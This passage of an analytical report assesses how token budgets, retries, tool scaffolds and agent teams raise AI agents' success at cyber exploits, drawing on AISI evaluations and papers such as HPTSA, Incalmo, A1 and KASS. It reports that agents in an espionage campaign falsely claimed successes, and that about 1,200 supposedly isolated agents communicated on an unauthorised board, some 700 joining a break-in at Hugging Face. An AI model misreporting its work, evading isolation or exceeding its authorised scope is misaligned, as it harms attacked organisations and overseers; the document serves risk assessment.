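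| Source and model | Chance of success | Increase in budget | Change in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, frontier estimate | 80% | 20 times | about 2 to 14 hours (7 times) |
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 20 times | about 40 minutes to 4 hours (6 times) |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 5 times | 3.1 to 10.5 hours (3.4 times) |

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

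The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it may extrapolate beyond the longest task tested. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote then that without this cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons.

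Ratios of time horizons can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. It found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length above that. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons in the table are all above 30 minutes, so equal ratios between them should represent more similar gains in ability, if the difficulty of cyber tasks rises with length in the same way.

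### The same task or a larger one

An attacker might spend more tokens to get a better chance at the same job or to take on a bigger one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse the two. Human workers also charge more for longer tasks, so an AI system that uses twice the compute on a task twice as long still costs the same fraction of what a person would. Redwood reserves the term *inference scaling* for spending a larger fraction of the human cost to get a better result.

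Redwood expects the length of task a model can complete to grow in proportion to spending up to some point, beyond which extra spending adds less and less. Better models would push that point further out. Redwood's graphs use invented data to illustrate this, so they aren't evidence for it, but AISI's estimates allow a rough comparison. In those estimates, a budget 20 times larger multiplied the time horizon by about seven. Proportional growth would have multiplied it by 20. The result is still much better than Redwood's example of poor returns, in which eight times the compute only doubles the horizon and 20 times the compute would multiply it by 2.7.

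The comparison is rough because AISI's budgets are upper limits, and agents that finish early use fewer tokens. Even so, running out of tokens doesn't seem to be the only thing that stops these models on long tasks.

The average gain per doubling of the token budget on a benchmark may not apply to a single contract. AISI suggests that the curve for a whole benchmark rises smoothly because each larger budget brings another group of longer tasks within reach. For one contract, the effect of a larger budget may be much more sudden. If an exploit takes at least 60 million tokens, raising the limit from 25 million to 50 million achieves nothing, but raising it to 100 million takes the chance of success from zero to something substantial. If another exploit usually takes 5 million tokens, all three limits give nearly the same result.

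### Results on "The Last Ones"

AISI reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", a long attack on its simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The network has about 20 machines in four parts, and the agent must get through all of them to take data from a protected database. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

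If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded a 0% success rate for every model. A bond calculated by multiplying that rate by the database's value would have been zero.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each version's true success rate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and from about 31% to 83% for six. The true rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ by less than the observed 30 percentage points, or not at all. These rates apply only to a network without active defenders.

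The benefit of a budget above 100 million tokens is less clear. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five attempts by the later version and found that its average progress had levelled off at a high point, though short of the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, at a much lower point, probably because it lacked the skill to go further. The other three models they analysed were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

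AISI's tests of open-weight models show that a low price doesn't make up for missing skill. These models are attractive to attackers because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's monitoring. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but none will reach the database if the model always stalls at the same step. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because a step was technically too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

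### Models released since July 2026

The newest models have needed even larger budgets because evaluators have given them harder targets. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

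GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All of its runs succeeded, and at least half used more than 73 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 50-million-token limit it uses for its puzzles, the measured success rate would have been at most 50%, assuming the model had worked in the same way.

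The same attack also cost less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, which had needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. If a designer had estimated the attacker's cost in the autumn, the estimate would have been more than twice the actual cost once GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

The test may have been too easy, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than intended. But better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results further, so the test may also have understated the models' abilities. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

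These results show success at only a few budgets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* doesn't fill in the rest, because it compares models without showing how success changes with budget. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper, assuming both models cost the same per token. The newer model therefore probably needs a smaller budget for a given exploit, but the comparison doesn't show how much more it would achieve with a larger one.

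The smart-contract tests also didn't measure what agents could do with more time. SCONE-bench stopped each run after 60 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated company network lasted 15 hours. Given a day, agents might exploit some of the contracts they couldn't exploit in an hour.

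## What do tools and teams of agents add?

An attacker can also change the software around the model by giving the agent better tools or dividing the work among several agents. Some researchers report that this multiplies the same model's success rate by four, or even twelve. But a team usually makes more tries than a single agent, so some of the reported gain may come from extra compute rather than teamwork.

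### How a team divides the work

Suppose the attacker in the savings-club example uses a team of agents. A planner reads the program and lists the parts that might contain a flaw. It sends one specialist to check who may use each function and another to look for rounding errors. Another agent turns the best lead into a script and tests it on the practice copy. The planner reads their short reports, then either sends a specialist back with more precise instructions or drops the idea.

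These agents can all run on the same model, but they differ in their instructions, tools and what they have read so far. Each specialist has its own context, so it doesn't have to read everything the others have tried, whereas a single agent accumulates all of it. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that ran 108 commands on a simulated company network, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. They think such long contexts make it harder for a model to keep to a plan.

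A planner can also help a team search for more types of flaw. According to Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a single agent has difficulty going back to try another type of flaw once it has started on one. A planner can start a different specialist instead. Each specialist can also have tools and reference documents for its own type of flaw that the others don't need.

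Comparing a team of specialists with a single attempt by one generalist can overstate the gain from specialization, because the team makes more attempts. Suppose a contract contains one flaw, which is equally likely to be any of six types, and an agent that looks for the right type finds it half the time. A generalist that picks a type at random succeeds in about 8% of attempts. A team with one specialist for each type succeeds 50% of the time, six times as often, but it makes six searches. Six independent attempts by the generalist would succeed 41% of the time, so assigning the types in advance adds only nine percentage points.

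The planner adds much more if the generalist looks for the same type of flaw in every attempt. Six attempts together then succeed only 16% of the time, because five sixths of the contracts have a different type.

A fair test of teamwork would therefore give the single agent as much compute as the whole team. Most published comparisons don't.

### HPTSA and its 14 vulnerabilities

In June 2024, Zhu and colleagues introduced HPTSA, which they believed was the first team of AI agents to carry out meaningful exploits. Its planner explores a website and decides which pages and types of flaw to pursue. A manager then chooses which specialists to run, reads their results and can rerun them with more detailed instructions. Of the six specialists, four each focus on one common type of web flaw, one uses a vulnerability scanner and one is a generalist.

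The researchers tested HPTSA on private copies of web applications with 14 real vulnerabilities, all published after their GPT-4 model's training data ended. Without being told what the flaws were, the team succeeded in 18% of its attempts with GPT-4 and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. Its success rate was 4.3 times as high for one attempt, and 2.0 times as high for five, as that of a single GPT-4 agent without a description of the flaw. A single agent given a description had 1.8 times the team's success rate over five attempts.

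The factor of 4.3 rests on too few successes to establish how large the team's advantage is. With five attempts at each of 14 vulnerabilities, the published rates imply about 13 successes in 70 attempts for the team and three for the single agent. Within five attempts, the team exploited six of the vulnerabilities (43%) and the single agent exploited three (21%). The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are about 21% to 67% for the team and about 8% to 48% for the single agent.

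One attempt by the team can also contain many tries. In an attempt that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the manager ran three specialists three times each, and one exploited its assigned vulnerability only on its third run. A single agent would also have done better with nine tries than with one. The single agent exploited about 21% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts, slightly more than the 18% the team exploited in one.

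However, the team's attempts cost $4.39 on average, not much more than the $3.52 in the group's earlier work with a single agent that received descriptions of the flaws. The costs aren't directly comparable, because an agent that knows the flaw may finish sooner, and HPTSA removed irrelevant parts of web pages to save tokens. But if a single agent without descriptions also cost about $3.52 per attempt, five of its attempts would have cost about four times as much as one by the team, for a similar result.

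Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Change to HPTSA | Success of one attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One generic agent in place of the specialists | 2.1 times lower | 50% lower |
| No reference documents | 2.1 times lower | 20% lower |
| Specialists chosen at random, with no planner or manager | 13 times lower | 6 times lower |

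The last row implies only one success in 70 attempts, so it is weak evidence that planning is by far the most important part. A second success would have halved the factor of 13. Removing the manager probably also removed many of the repeated runs, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of compute either.

Better planning didn't help when the team couldn't find the vulnerable part of the application. One vulnerability was at an address that didn't appear on any page of the website, and the team never exploited it. The scaffold also didn't make up for weaker models. Two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, exploited none of the 14 vulnerabilities in the same scaffold, partly because they kept repeating the same wrong approach and partly because they refused.

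### Tools and feedback in A1

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested A1, a single agent with six tools designed for smart contracts. Four gather information by fetching the contract's code, recovering the settings its creator chose, reading its current state and stripping out irrelevant code. The other two together serve as a verifier. One runs a candidate exploit on a copy of the ledger, and the other converts the proceeds into the blockchain's own currency.

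If an exploit fails, the agent receives a record of what happened and the reason it failed. It can then revise the exploit, up to five turns per run.

The researchers tested A1 on 36 past attacks on smart contracts, running each of six models twice per attack for a total of 432 runs. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the 36 contracts. Of the 36, 27 came from VERITE, a benchmark for conventional automated contract-testing tools. A1 exploited 17 of those 27 (63%), while ItyFuzz, an existing tool, exploited ten.

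The paper calls 62.96% a success rate per attempt and lists it, along with simulated delays, among the inputs to a profit model. But that rate is the share of contracts exploited in at least one of twelve runs. Individual runs on these contracts succeeded 72 times out of 324, or 22.2%, little more than a third of the published figure.

Results also varied widely between models and between contracts. Across all 36 contracts, OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54.2% of its runs, while Gemini Flash succeeded in 15.3%. Four of the 17 VERITE exploits earned practically nothing, and one contract accounted for 92% of the $9.33 million that A1 could have taken in total.

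More turns helped, though the first extra one helped most.

| Turns allowed | Average success per run | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | – |
| 2 | 17.1% | 9.7 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 28.7% | 2.8 |

These turns aren't independent attempts, because the agent remembers its earlier exploits and learns why they failed. This feedback seems to have helped. If the attempts were independent, the success rate among unsolved cases wouldn't be expected to rise from one attempt to the next, since the easier cases tend to be solved first. In A1, 32 of 432 runs (7.4%) succeeded on the first turn, and 42 of the remaining 400 (10.5%) succeeded on the second. For o3-pro, the rate rose from 14% on the first turn to 27% on the second.

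On the remaining turns, about 4% to 6% of the unfinished runs succeeded. Feedback helped less when the error message was too general. Gervais and Zhou report that agents could then keep trying variations of the same trade instead of looking for a different flaw.

The tools also limit which exploits are possible. One of the ten contracts that A1 never exploited required time to pass during the attack, but A1 tested each exploit in a single call, which gave it no natural way to let time pass. A missing tool can thus make a target unexploitable for an agent, however many times it tries. Adding the tool would then raise q in the formula q × (1 − (1 − p)^k).

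Gervais and Zhou compared models and numbers of turns, so their results don't show how much each tool contributed. They ran only one agent at a time and suggest that several agents or longer runs might do better.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so they might no longer need much help from a scaffold. The best test is to run one recent model in two scaffolds on the same targets.

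Singer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with two scaffolds on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. One scaffold was Incalmo. In the other, simpler scaffold, the model typed commands directly, following instructions that the researchers had written with a security expert. Each system had five trials per network, of up to 75 minutes each, and succeeded on a network if it captured at least one important machine or file in any trial. The simpler scaffold succeeded on three networks and Incalmo on 37.

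Incalmo uses the model mainly as a planner. The model chooses from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry them out with established security tools. Other programs record what the system has learnt about the network and work out possible routes through it. The model can look up this information, so less of it has to stay in the model's context.

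The researchers then tested modified versions of Incalmo on fewer networks. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. When they kept the tasks but stopped the models from looking up the recorded information, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Finally, they replaced all the programs that carried out tasks with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. This team of language models failed on all three networks tested, although the same planner succeeded on them with the original programs.

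Most of Incalmo's advantage came from reliable software, and adding more language-model agents made its performance worse. The software already contained exploits for known flaws, which the model would otherwise have had to write itself. This also made small models much more useful. Out of ten networks, smaller models in Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models in the simpler scaffold succeeded on two. Incalmo's code is public, so an attacker wouldn't need to build such a system from scratch. A bond based on a small model's results in a basic scaffold could therefore be far too low.

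Incalmo's success rate may be lower elsewhere. The same researchers designed both the system and the networks, which contained only known types of weakness and had no defenders. Incalmo could also succeed on a network without taking everything of value. Even with its five trials combined, it captured all the important machines or files on only nine of the 40 networks. Newer models may need less help, since Claude Mythos Preview got far into AISI's 32-step network attack with only a simple scaffold.

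### KASS on small contracts

In *Beyond Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a large difference on smart contracts. Their system, KASS, has three agents. A planner looks up reports on similar flaws and writes an attack plan, a second agent turns the plan into code, and a third runs and repairs the code. If the repairs don't work, the planner makes a new plan.

Researchers tested KASS and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 104 contracts with known flaws, running both with DeepSeek-V3.2. KASS succeeded on 84.6% of the contracts and Claude Code on 20.2%. The model succeeded on only 9.6% when asked directly for an exploit, with no chance to correct mistakes. The paper's headline figure of 94.2% comes from KASS with GPT-5.1, so the gap between that figure and Claude Code's 20.2% reflects a different model as well as a better scaffold.

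Even when both tools use the same model, KASS's fourfold advantage over Claude Code depends heavily on one type of flaw. Claude Code failed on all 52 contracts with that flaw, while KASS succeeded on 45. On the other 52 contracts, KASS succeeded on 83% and Claude Code on 40%, so KASS's advantage was about twofold. The success test also favoured KASS because it included rules about the code's form, and KASS includes those rules in its agents' instructions.

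Zhang and colleagues explain that Claude Code often wrote tests that set up the contract or printed messages without exploiting the flaw. KASS could make a similar mistake, since it writes its own definition of success for each contract. In a second experiment with 11 contracts from public vulnerability records, two of KASS's tests passed without running the vulnerable code. The researchers counted these as failures, and an attacker could detect them by checking the balance.

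Much of KASS's advantage came from running the code and learning from the result. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its success rate fell from 84.6% to 30% without the repair step, and to 65.4% without the option to replan. Removing the repair step hurt GPT-5.1 even more, cutting its success rate from 94.2% to 22.4%. But Gemini 3 Flash still succeeded on 68.7% of the contracts without repair, because it wrote cleaner code the first time. The same scaffold feature can therefore help one model much more than another.

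Some of the difference between direct requests and KASS may also come from refusals rather than skill. GPT-5.1 refused 51% of the direct requests and succeeded on 69% of the rest. An attacker who avoids refusals can use ability the model already has, so a low success rate caused by refusals is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

### A smaller gain with GPT-5

Bouchari and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on their 30 web-security puzzles. Their second version added an evaluator to the single GPT-5 agent. The evaluator assesses each proposed action and can prompt the agent to reconsider it. A third version also had a planner, which explores the target first and gives both of the other agents a plan.

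| Scaffold, all with GPT-5 | Successful runs out of 90 | Puzzles solved in all three runs | Puzzles solved at least once | Average cost | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45 | 12 | 19 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With evaluator | 50 | 14 | 19 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| With planner and evaluator | 53 | 16 | 19 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

On the 19 puzzles that each version could solve, the success rate per run rose from 79% for the single agent to 93% for the full team. In the formula, p rose while q apparently stayed the same. The team therefore helps an attacker who has only one attempt, but after three attempts the single agent has solved as many puzzles. With only 30 puzzles, some of the difference in successful runs could be due to chance.

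Extra compute doesn't explain this gain, because the full team cost a third less than the single agent. The cost per successful run was about 44% lower. In failed runs, the single agent often moved between irrelevant ideas, while the team tended to stop earlier. However, the team took nearly three times as long, which could matter if someone might fix the flaw first.

A better model helped more than a better scaffold. The single agent solved nine puzzles with the older GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Adding the planner and evaluator to GPT-5 didn't raise the total further.

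The planner correctly identified the flaw in 23 puzzles, and the team exploited 19 of these. Three of the other four required a web browser, which the team didn't have. Another required several actions at once, but the team could only take one at a time. These failures suggest that the right tools could help the team solve more puzzles, which extra planning didn't do. The researchers think it would be harder to fix failures that came from misunderstanding what an application was supposed to do.

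### Why the multipliers don't transfer

The comparisons with the same model give very different multipliers.

| Source and model | Simpler scaffold | Fuller scaffold | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4, one attempt | about 4% | 18% | 4.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4, five attempts | about 21% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Singer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, five trials | 7.5% | 92.5% | 12.3 |
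| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2% | 84.6% | 4.2 |
| Bouchari and colleagues, GPT-5, one run | 50.0% | 58.9% | 1.2 |
| Bouchari and colleagues, GPT-5, three runs | 63.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |

The largest multipliers come from tests in which the simpler scaffold almost always failed. A system that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, so one can't apply Incalmo's factor of 12.3 to another agent. The multipliers also depend on the targets, the tools and how good the simpler scaffold was. Even the fuller scaffolds don't give an upper limit on an attacker's success, because the attacker can keep improving a scaffold after the test or have a model improve it automatically.

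Multiplying the gain from a team by the gain from repeated attempts would also be wrong. In the HPTSA test, allowing five attempts instead of one multiplied the single agent's success rate by about five, and using a team multiplied it by 4.3. Multiplying the original rate of about 4% by both factors gives more than 90%, but the team exploited only 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts. Retries and teamwork succeeded on some of the same vulnerabilities, and some others were out of reach for both.

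### When a general coding agent is enough

An attacker may not need a specialised team. Bouchari and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, running it once on each puzzle. It solved 19 of the 30, while the GPT-5 team averaged about 18 per round of runs. Claude Code can start additional agents by itself but rarely did. It cost $1.26 per puzzle, about twice as much as the team. Because the two systems used different models, we can't tell whether Claude Code's scaffold was as good as the team's or whether Opus 4.5 made up for a worse one.

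General coding agents have also done well on smart contracts when they had suitable tools. In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues gave them tools to read contracts and their past state, and a tool to run an exploit on a copy of the ledger and measure its profit. On 200 cases, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 captured an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 captured 42.3%. Agents used the profit measurements to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing, and often spent many steps making no money before they found a working exploit and raised their profit to the full amount within a few more steps.

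Huang and colleagues gave these agents a considerable advantage by telling them which function was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had. In a separate test without this information, the best agent correctly identified both in 37.5% of cases. An attacker who has to find the flaw first would probably capture less than 43.7% of the profit. In a team, the planner finds the flaw, so CyberChainBench leaves out the work where a planner might help most.

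It also doesn't show which coding agent has the best scaffold, because each model ran in only one agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI captured 20.2% of the profit at $14.92 per case, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in the open-source OpenCode captured 36.6% at $0.37 per case. The difference could come from the models or the scaffolds, but higher spending didn't guarantee a better result.

A general coding agent seems most likely to match a specialised team if its model can plan well by itself, it has the tools the target requires and it can reliably check whether it has succeeded. In the web puzzles, Claude Code had a strong model and could confirm success by finding a flag. In the comparison with KASS, it used DeepSeek-V3.2 and wrote tests that could pass without exploiting anything. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so they don't show which condition matters most.

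### Two observed attacks

Attackers have also used teams of agents outside laboratory tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The attackers divided the work among several agents and broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The agents sometimes reported false successes, so the attackers had to check their results. The report doesn't compare the campaign with a single agent or a human team attacking the same organisations, so it can't show how much dividing the work helped.

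The second case involved far more agents, and nobody had assigned them to work as a team. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody ran the same attack with 700 agents that couldn't communicate, so we don't know whether the attack succeeded because the agents shared information or because there were so many of them.

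## Which use of a fixed compute budget helps an attacker most?

Few attackers can run 700 agents. An attacker with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it among more attempts, longer attempts and improvements to the agent. The best division depends on the model, the number of targets and whether the attacker can reset those targets.

### Before the attack or during it

Wei and colleagues distinguish *adaptation-time compute*, which improves the agent before the attack, from *deployment-time compute*, which runs it against the target. An attacker targeting the savings club could first train the model on exploits of similar contracts, or leave the model as it is and make more attempts on the club's contract.

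Because the attacker can reuse an improved agent, the best choice depends on the number of targets. If preparation costs F and the attacker then makes k attempts on each of m targets, at a cost of c per attempt, the total is

total cost = F + m × k × c

F reduces the budget left for extra attempts when the attacker has only one target, but it is a small part of the total when there are thousands. Even a slight improvement in the agent can then be worthwhile.

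Much of the preparation can consist of running the model. To train a model on its own successes, the attacker first has to run it on practice targets and collect the attempts that worked. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) similarly divides *inference compute*, the compute used to run a model, in AI development generally into what serves users and what a developer uses inside a training programme.

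### Five options on 36 puzzles

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use compute on an agent that ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 32 billion parameters. Three of them use compute during the attack: more attempts, more rounds within each attempt, and prompt refinement. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next.

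The other two options use compute beforehand. In self-training, the researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at practice puzzles. In workflow refinement, the model proposed new ways to organise the agent's steps, and the researchers tested each one on the practice puzzles. The agent had no outside information and no help from a stronger model.

The researchers tested the effect of more attempts and more rounds on three sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. InterCode CTF is the set from the high-school contest, NYU CTF has 200 puzzles from a university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 puzzles from four other competitions. The researchers tested the remaining options only on InterCode CTF, with 54 puzzles for practice and 36 for the test.

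The main comparison used a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which cost less than $36. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on average. The best use of the budget raised this success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points. Because the budget covered all 36 puzzles, the improvement cost about a dollar per target.

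The researchers also counted the puzzles that each version failed to solve, which gives the averages below. The rows don't all represent the same amount of compute.

| Version of the agent | When it uses the extra compute | Puzzles solved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, one attempt of 20 rounds | – | 19.8 or 20.9 |
| One attempt of 30 rounds | During the attack | 20.9 |
| Self-training, one attempt | Before | 19.2 to 19.4 |
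| Workflow refinement, one attempt | Before | 22.6 to 22.8 |
| Ten separate attempts | During | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts with prompt refinement | During | 29.3 |

The first row has two values because the paper gives two averages for the same agent. They differ by more than one puzzle, which gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance.

### When the attacker can reset the target

For targets that the attacker can reset, Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement first. They also found large gains from plain repeated attempts, which did nearly as well. From the second attempt to the tenth, prompt refinement was never ahead by more than 0.9 puzzles.

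Prompt refinement also uses more compute per attempt. Eight GPU-hours allowed at most 15 attempts per puzzle with refinement, but up to 33 without it. Without refinement, the agent was still solving about 0.3 more puzzles per attempt at the tenth attempt, so the additional attempts might be enough to close the gap. The failure counts therefore don't establish whether refinement or plain repetition is better for the same amount of compute.

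Longer attempts were less useful for this model. The same budget allowed 33 attempts of up to 20 rounds but only five attempts of up to 50 rounds. A single attempt also stopped improving at 40 rounds. In one example with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent repeated the same response from the fifth round on.

Improving the agent beforehand used most of the budget. Self-training took 1.7 GPU-hours to collect successful attempts and 4.3 to train the model, which left enough for at most three attempts at each test puzzle. Each round of workflow refinement took about 2.1 GPU-hours.

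An attacker with more targets might rank the options differently. One attempt at a puzzle took about two GPU-minutes on average, so two rounds of workflow refinement use as much compute as more than 100 attempts on a single target. Spread across 3,600 targets, the same two rounds would add about four GPU-seconds per target. However, the improvement would have to carry over to those targets, and the experiment is a favourable case for this because its practice and test puzzles came from the same contest.

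### When the attacker has one chance

Wei and colleagues assume that a stateful target allows only one attempt, which rules out retries and prompt refinement. Judging by the failure counts, workflow refinement is then the most successful option. It solved about 63% of the puzzles, while the unmodified agent solved 55% with a limit of 20 rounds and 58% with a limit of 30.

The value of self-training is unclear. The researchers report that five passes through the training examples improved the agent's results on the test puzzles. But according to their failure counts, the agent solved 19.2 puzzles in a single attempt after this training, down from 19.8 before it.

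This ranking comes from tests that used the same puzzles and counted a single attempt, so no target kept a record of earlier attempts, locked an account or blocked the agent after a mistake.

### How far the results apply

The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between runs, but not the choice of puzzles. With 36 puzzles, that choice alone could give a 58% success rate a margin of error as high as 16 percentage points. Testing every option on the same puzzles reduces the error in the comparison, but a lead of two or three puzzles is still weak evidence.

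Some of the improvement from workflow refinement also came from eliminating formatting errors. In an average round of single attempts, the unmodified agent failed on 16.2 puzzles, 2.9 of them because the scaffold couldn't read its responses. A better model might not make these errors, and would then have less to gain.

The small model rarely solved harder puzzles, even with more rounds. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased its single-attempt success rate from 2.6% to 3.4% on NYU CTF and from 5% to about 6% on Cybench. The 40% gain on InterCode therefore can't be used as a general multiplier for other models or targets.

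It isn't an upper limit either. Wei and colleagues note that a real attacker could add web browsing, inspect the failures in person or use more sophisticated training. According to *The “Bubble” of Risk*, their paper, a company greatly increases the opportunities for attack if it offers to fine-tune its models for customers or lets them send repeated queries. An attacker may therefore be able to use some of these options without a copy of the model.

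### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues tested much newer models, but their comparison of serial and parallel compute doesn't include cyber tasks. Their main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench, FrontierMath (mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge). For its other two benchmarks, AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles and "The Last Ones", the study used existing results from an overlapping set of models.

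Agents could submit several answers per attempt. In half of the main experiment's attempts, they learnt whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other half, they learnt only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. In the cyber tests, every agent learnt whether it had succeeded, so the study can't measure how much feedback helps with an exploit.

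To compare serial and parallel compute, the researchers kept the total token budget fixed and divided it among one, two, five or ten attempts. The percentages below are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Total token budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
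| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the agent runs code and works with tools, as it would in an attack. Splitting the budget across ten attempts beat spending it on one only when the total reached several million tokens, and the final advantage was small. With a smaller budget, each of the ten attempts was too short. McFadyen and colleagues call these benchmarks stateful because files and settings persist while the agent works, but Wei and colleagues would call them non-stateful because the researchers could start every attempt afresh.

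The comparison may favour ten attempts over a single long one for two reasons. First, the rule against repeated answers often ended the long attempt well before it reached the budget, so ten attempts could use much more compute. The rule ended nearly all the attempts on HealthBench and, on Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of those with feedback and 98% of those without. Second, the researchers pooled attempts with and without feedback. A full group of ten always included five with feedback, while a single attempt had a 50% chance of having it. This could explain part of the advantage of ten attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback helped most.

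An attacker doesn't have to fix the split in advance. With a verifier, they could start one long attempt, stop it when the agent begins to repeat itself, and use the remaining tokens for a new attempt. McFadyen and colleagues didn't test strategies like this.

The evidence from cyber tasks is mixed. On easy puzzles, the small Qwen model gained more from short retries than from longer attempts. But no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would have made each one too short.

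### Why newer models gain less from retries and more from length

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget across attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one, although the comparison includes only twelve problems. Extra runs on SCONE-bench also helped newer models less. Larger token budgets, however, helped newer models more on the capture-the-flag puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

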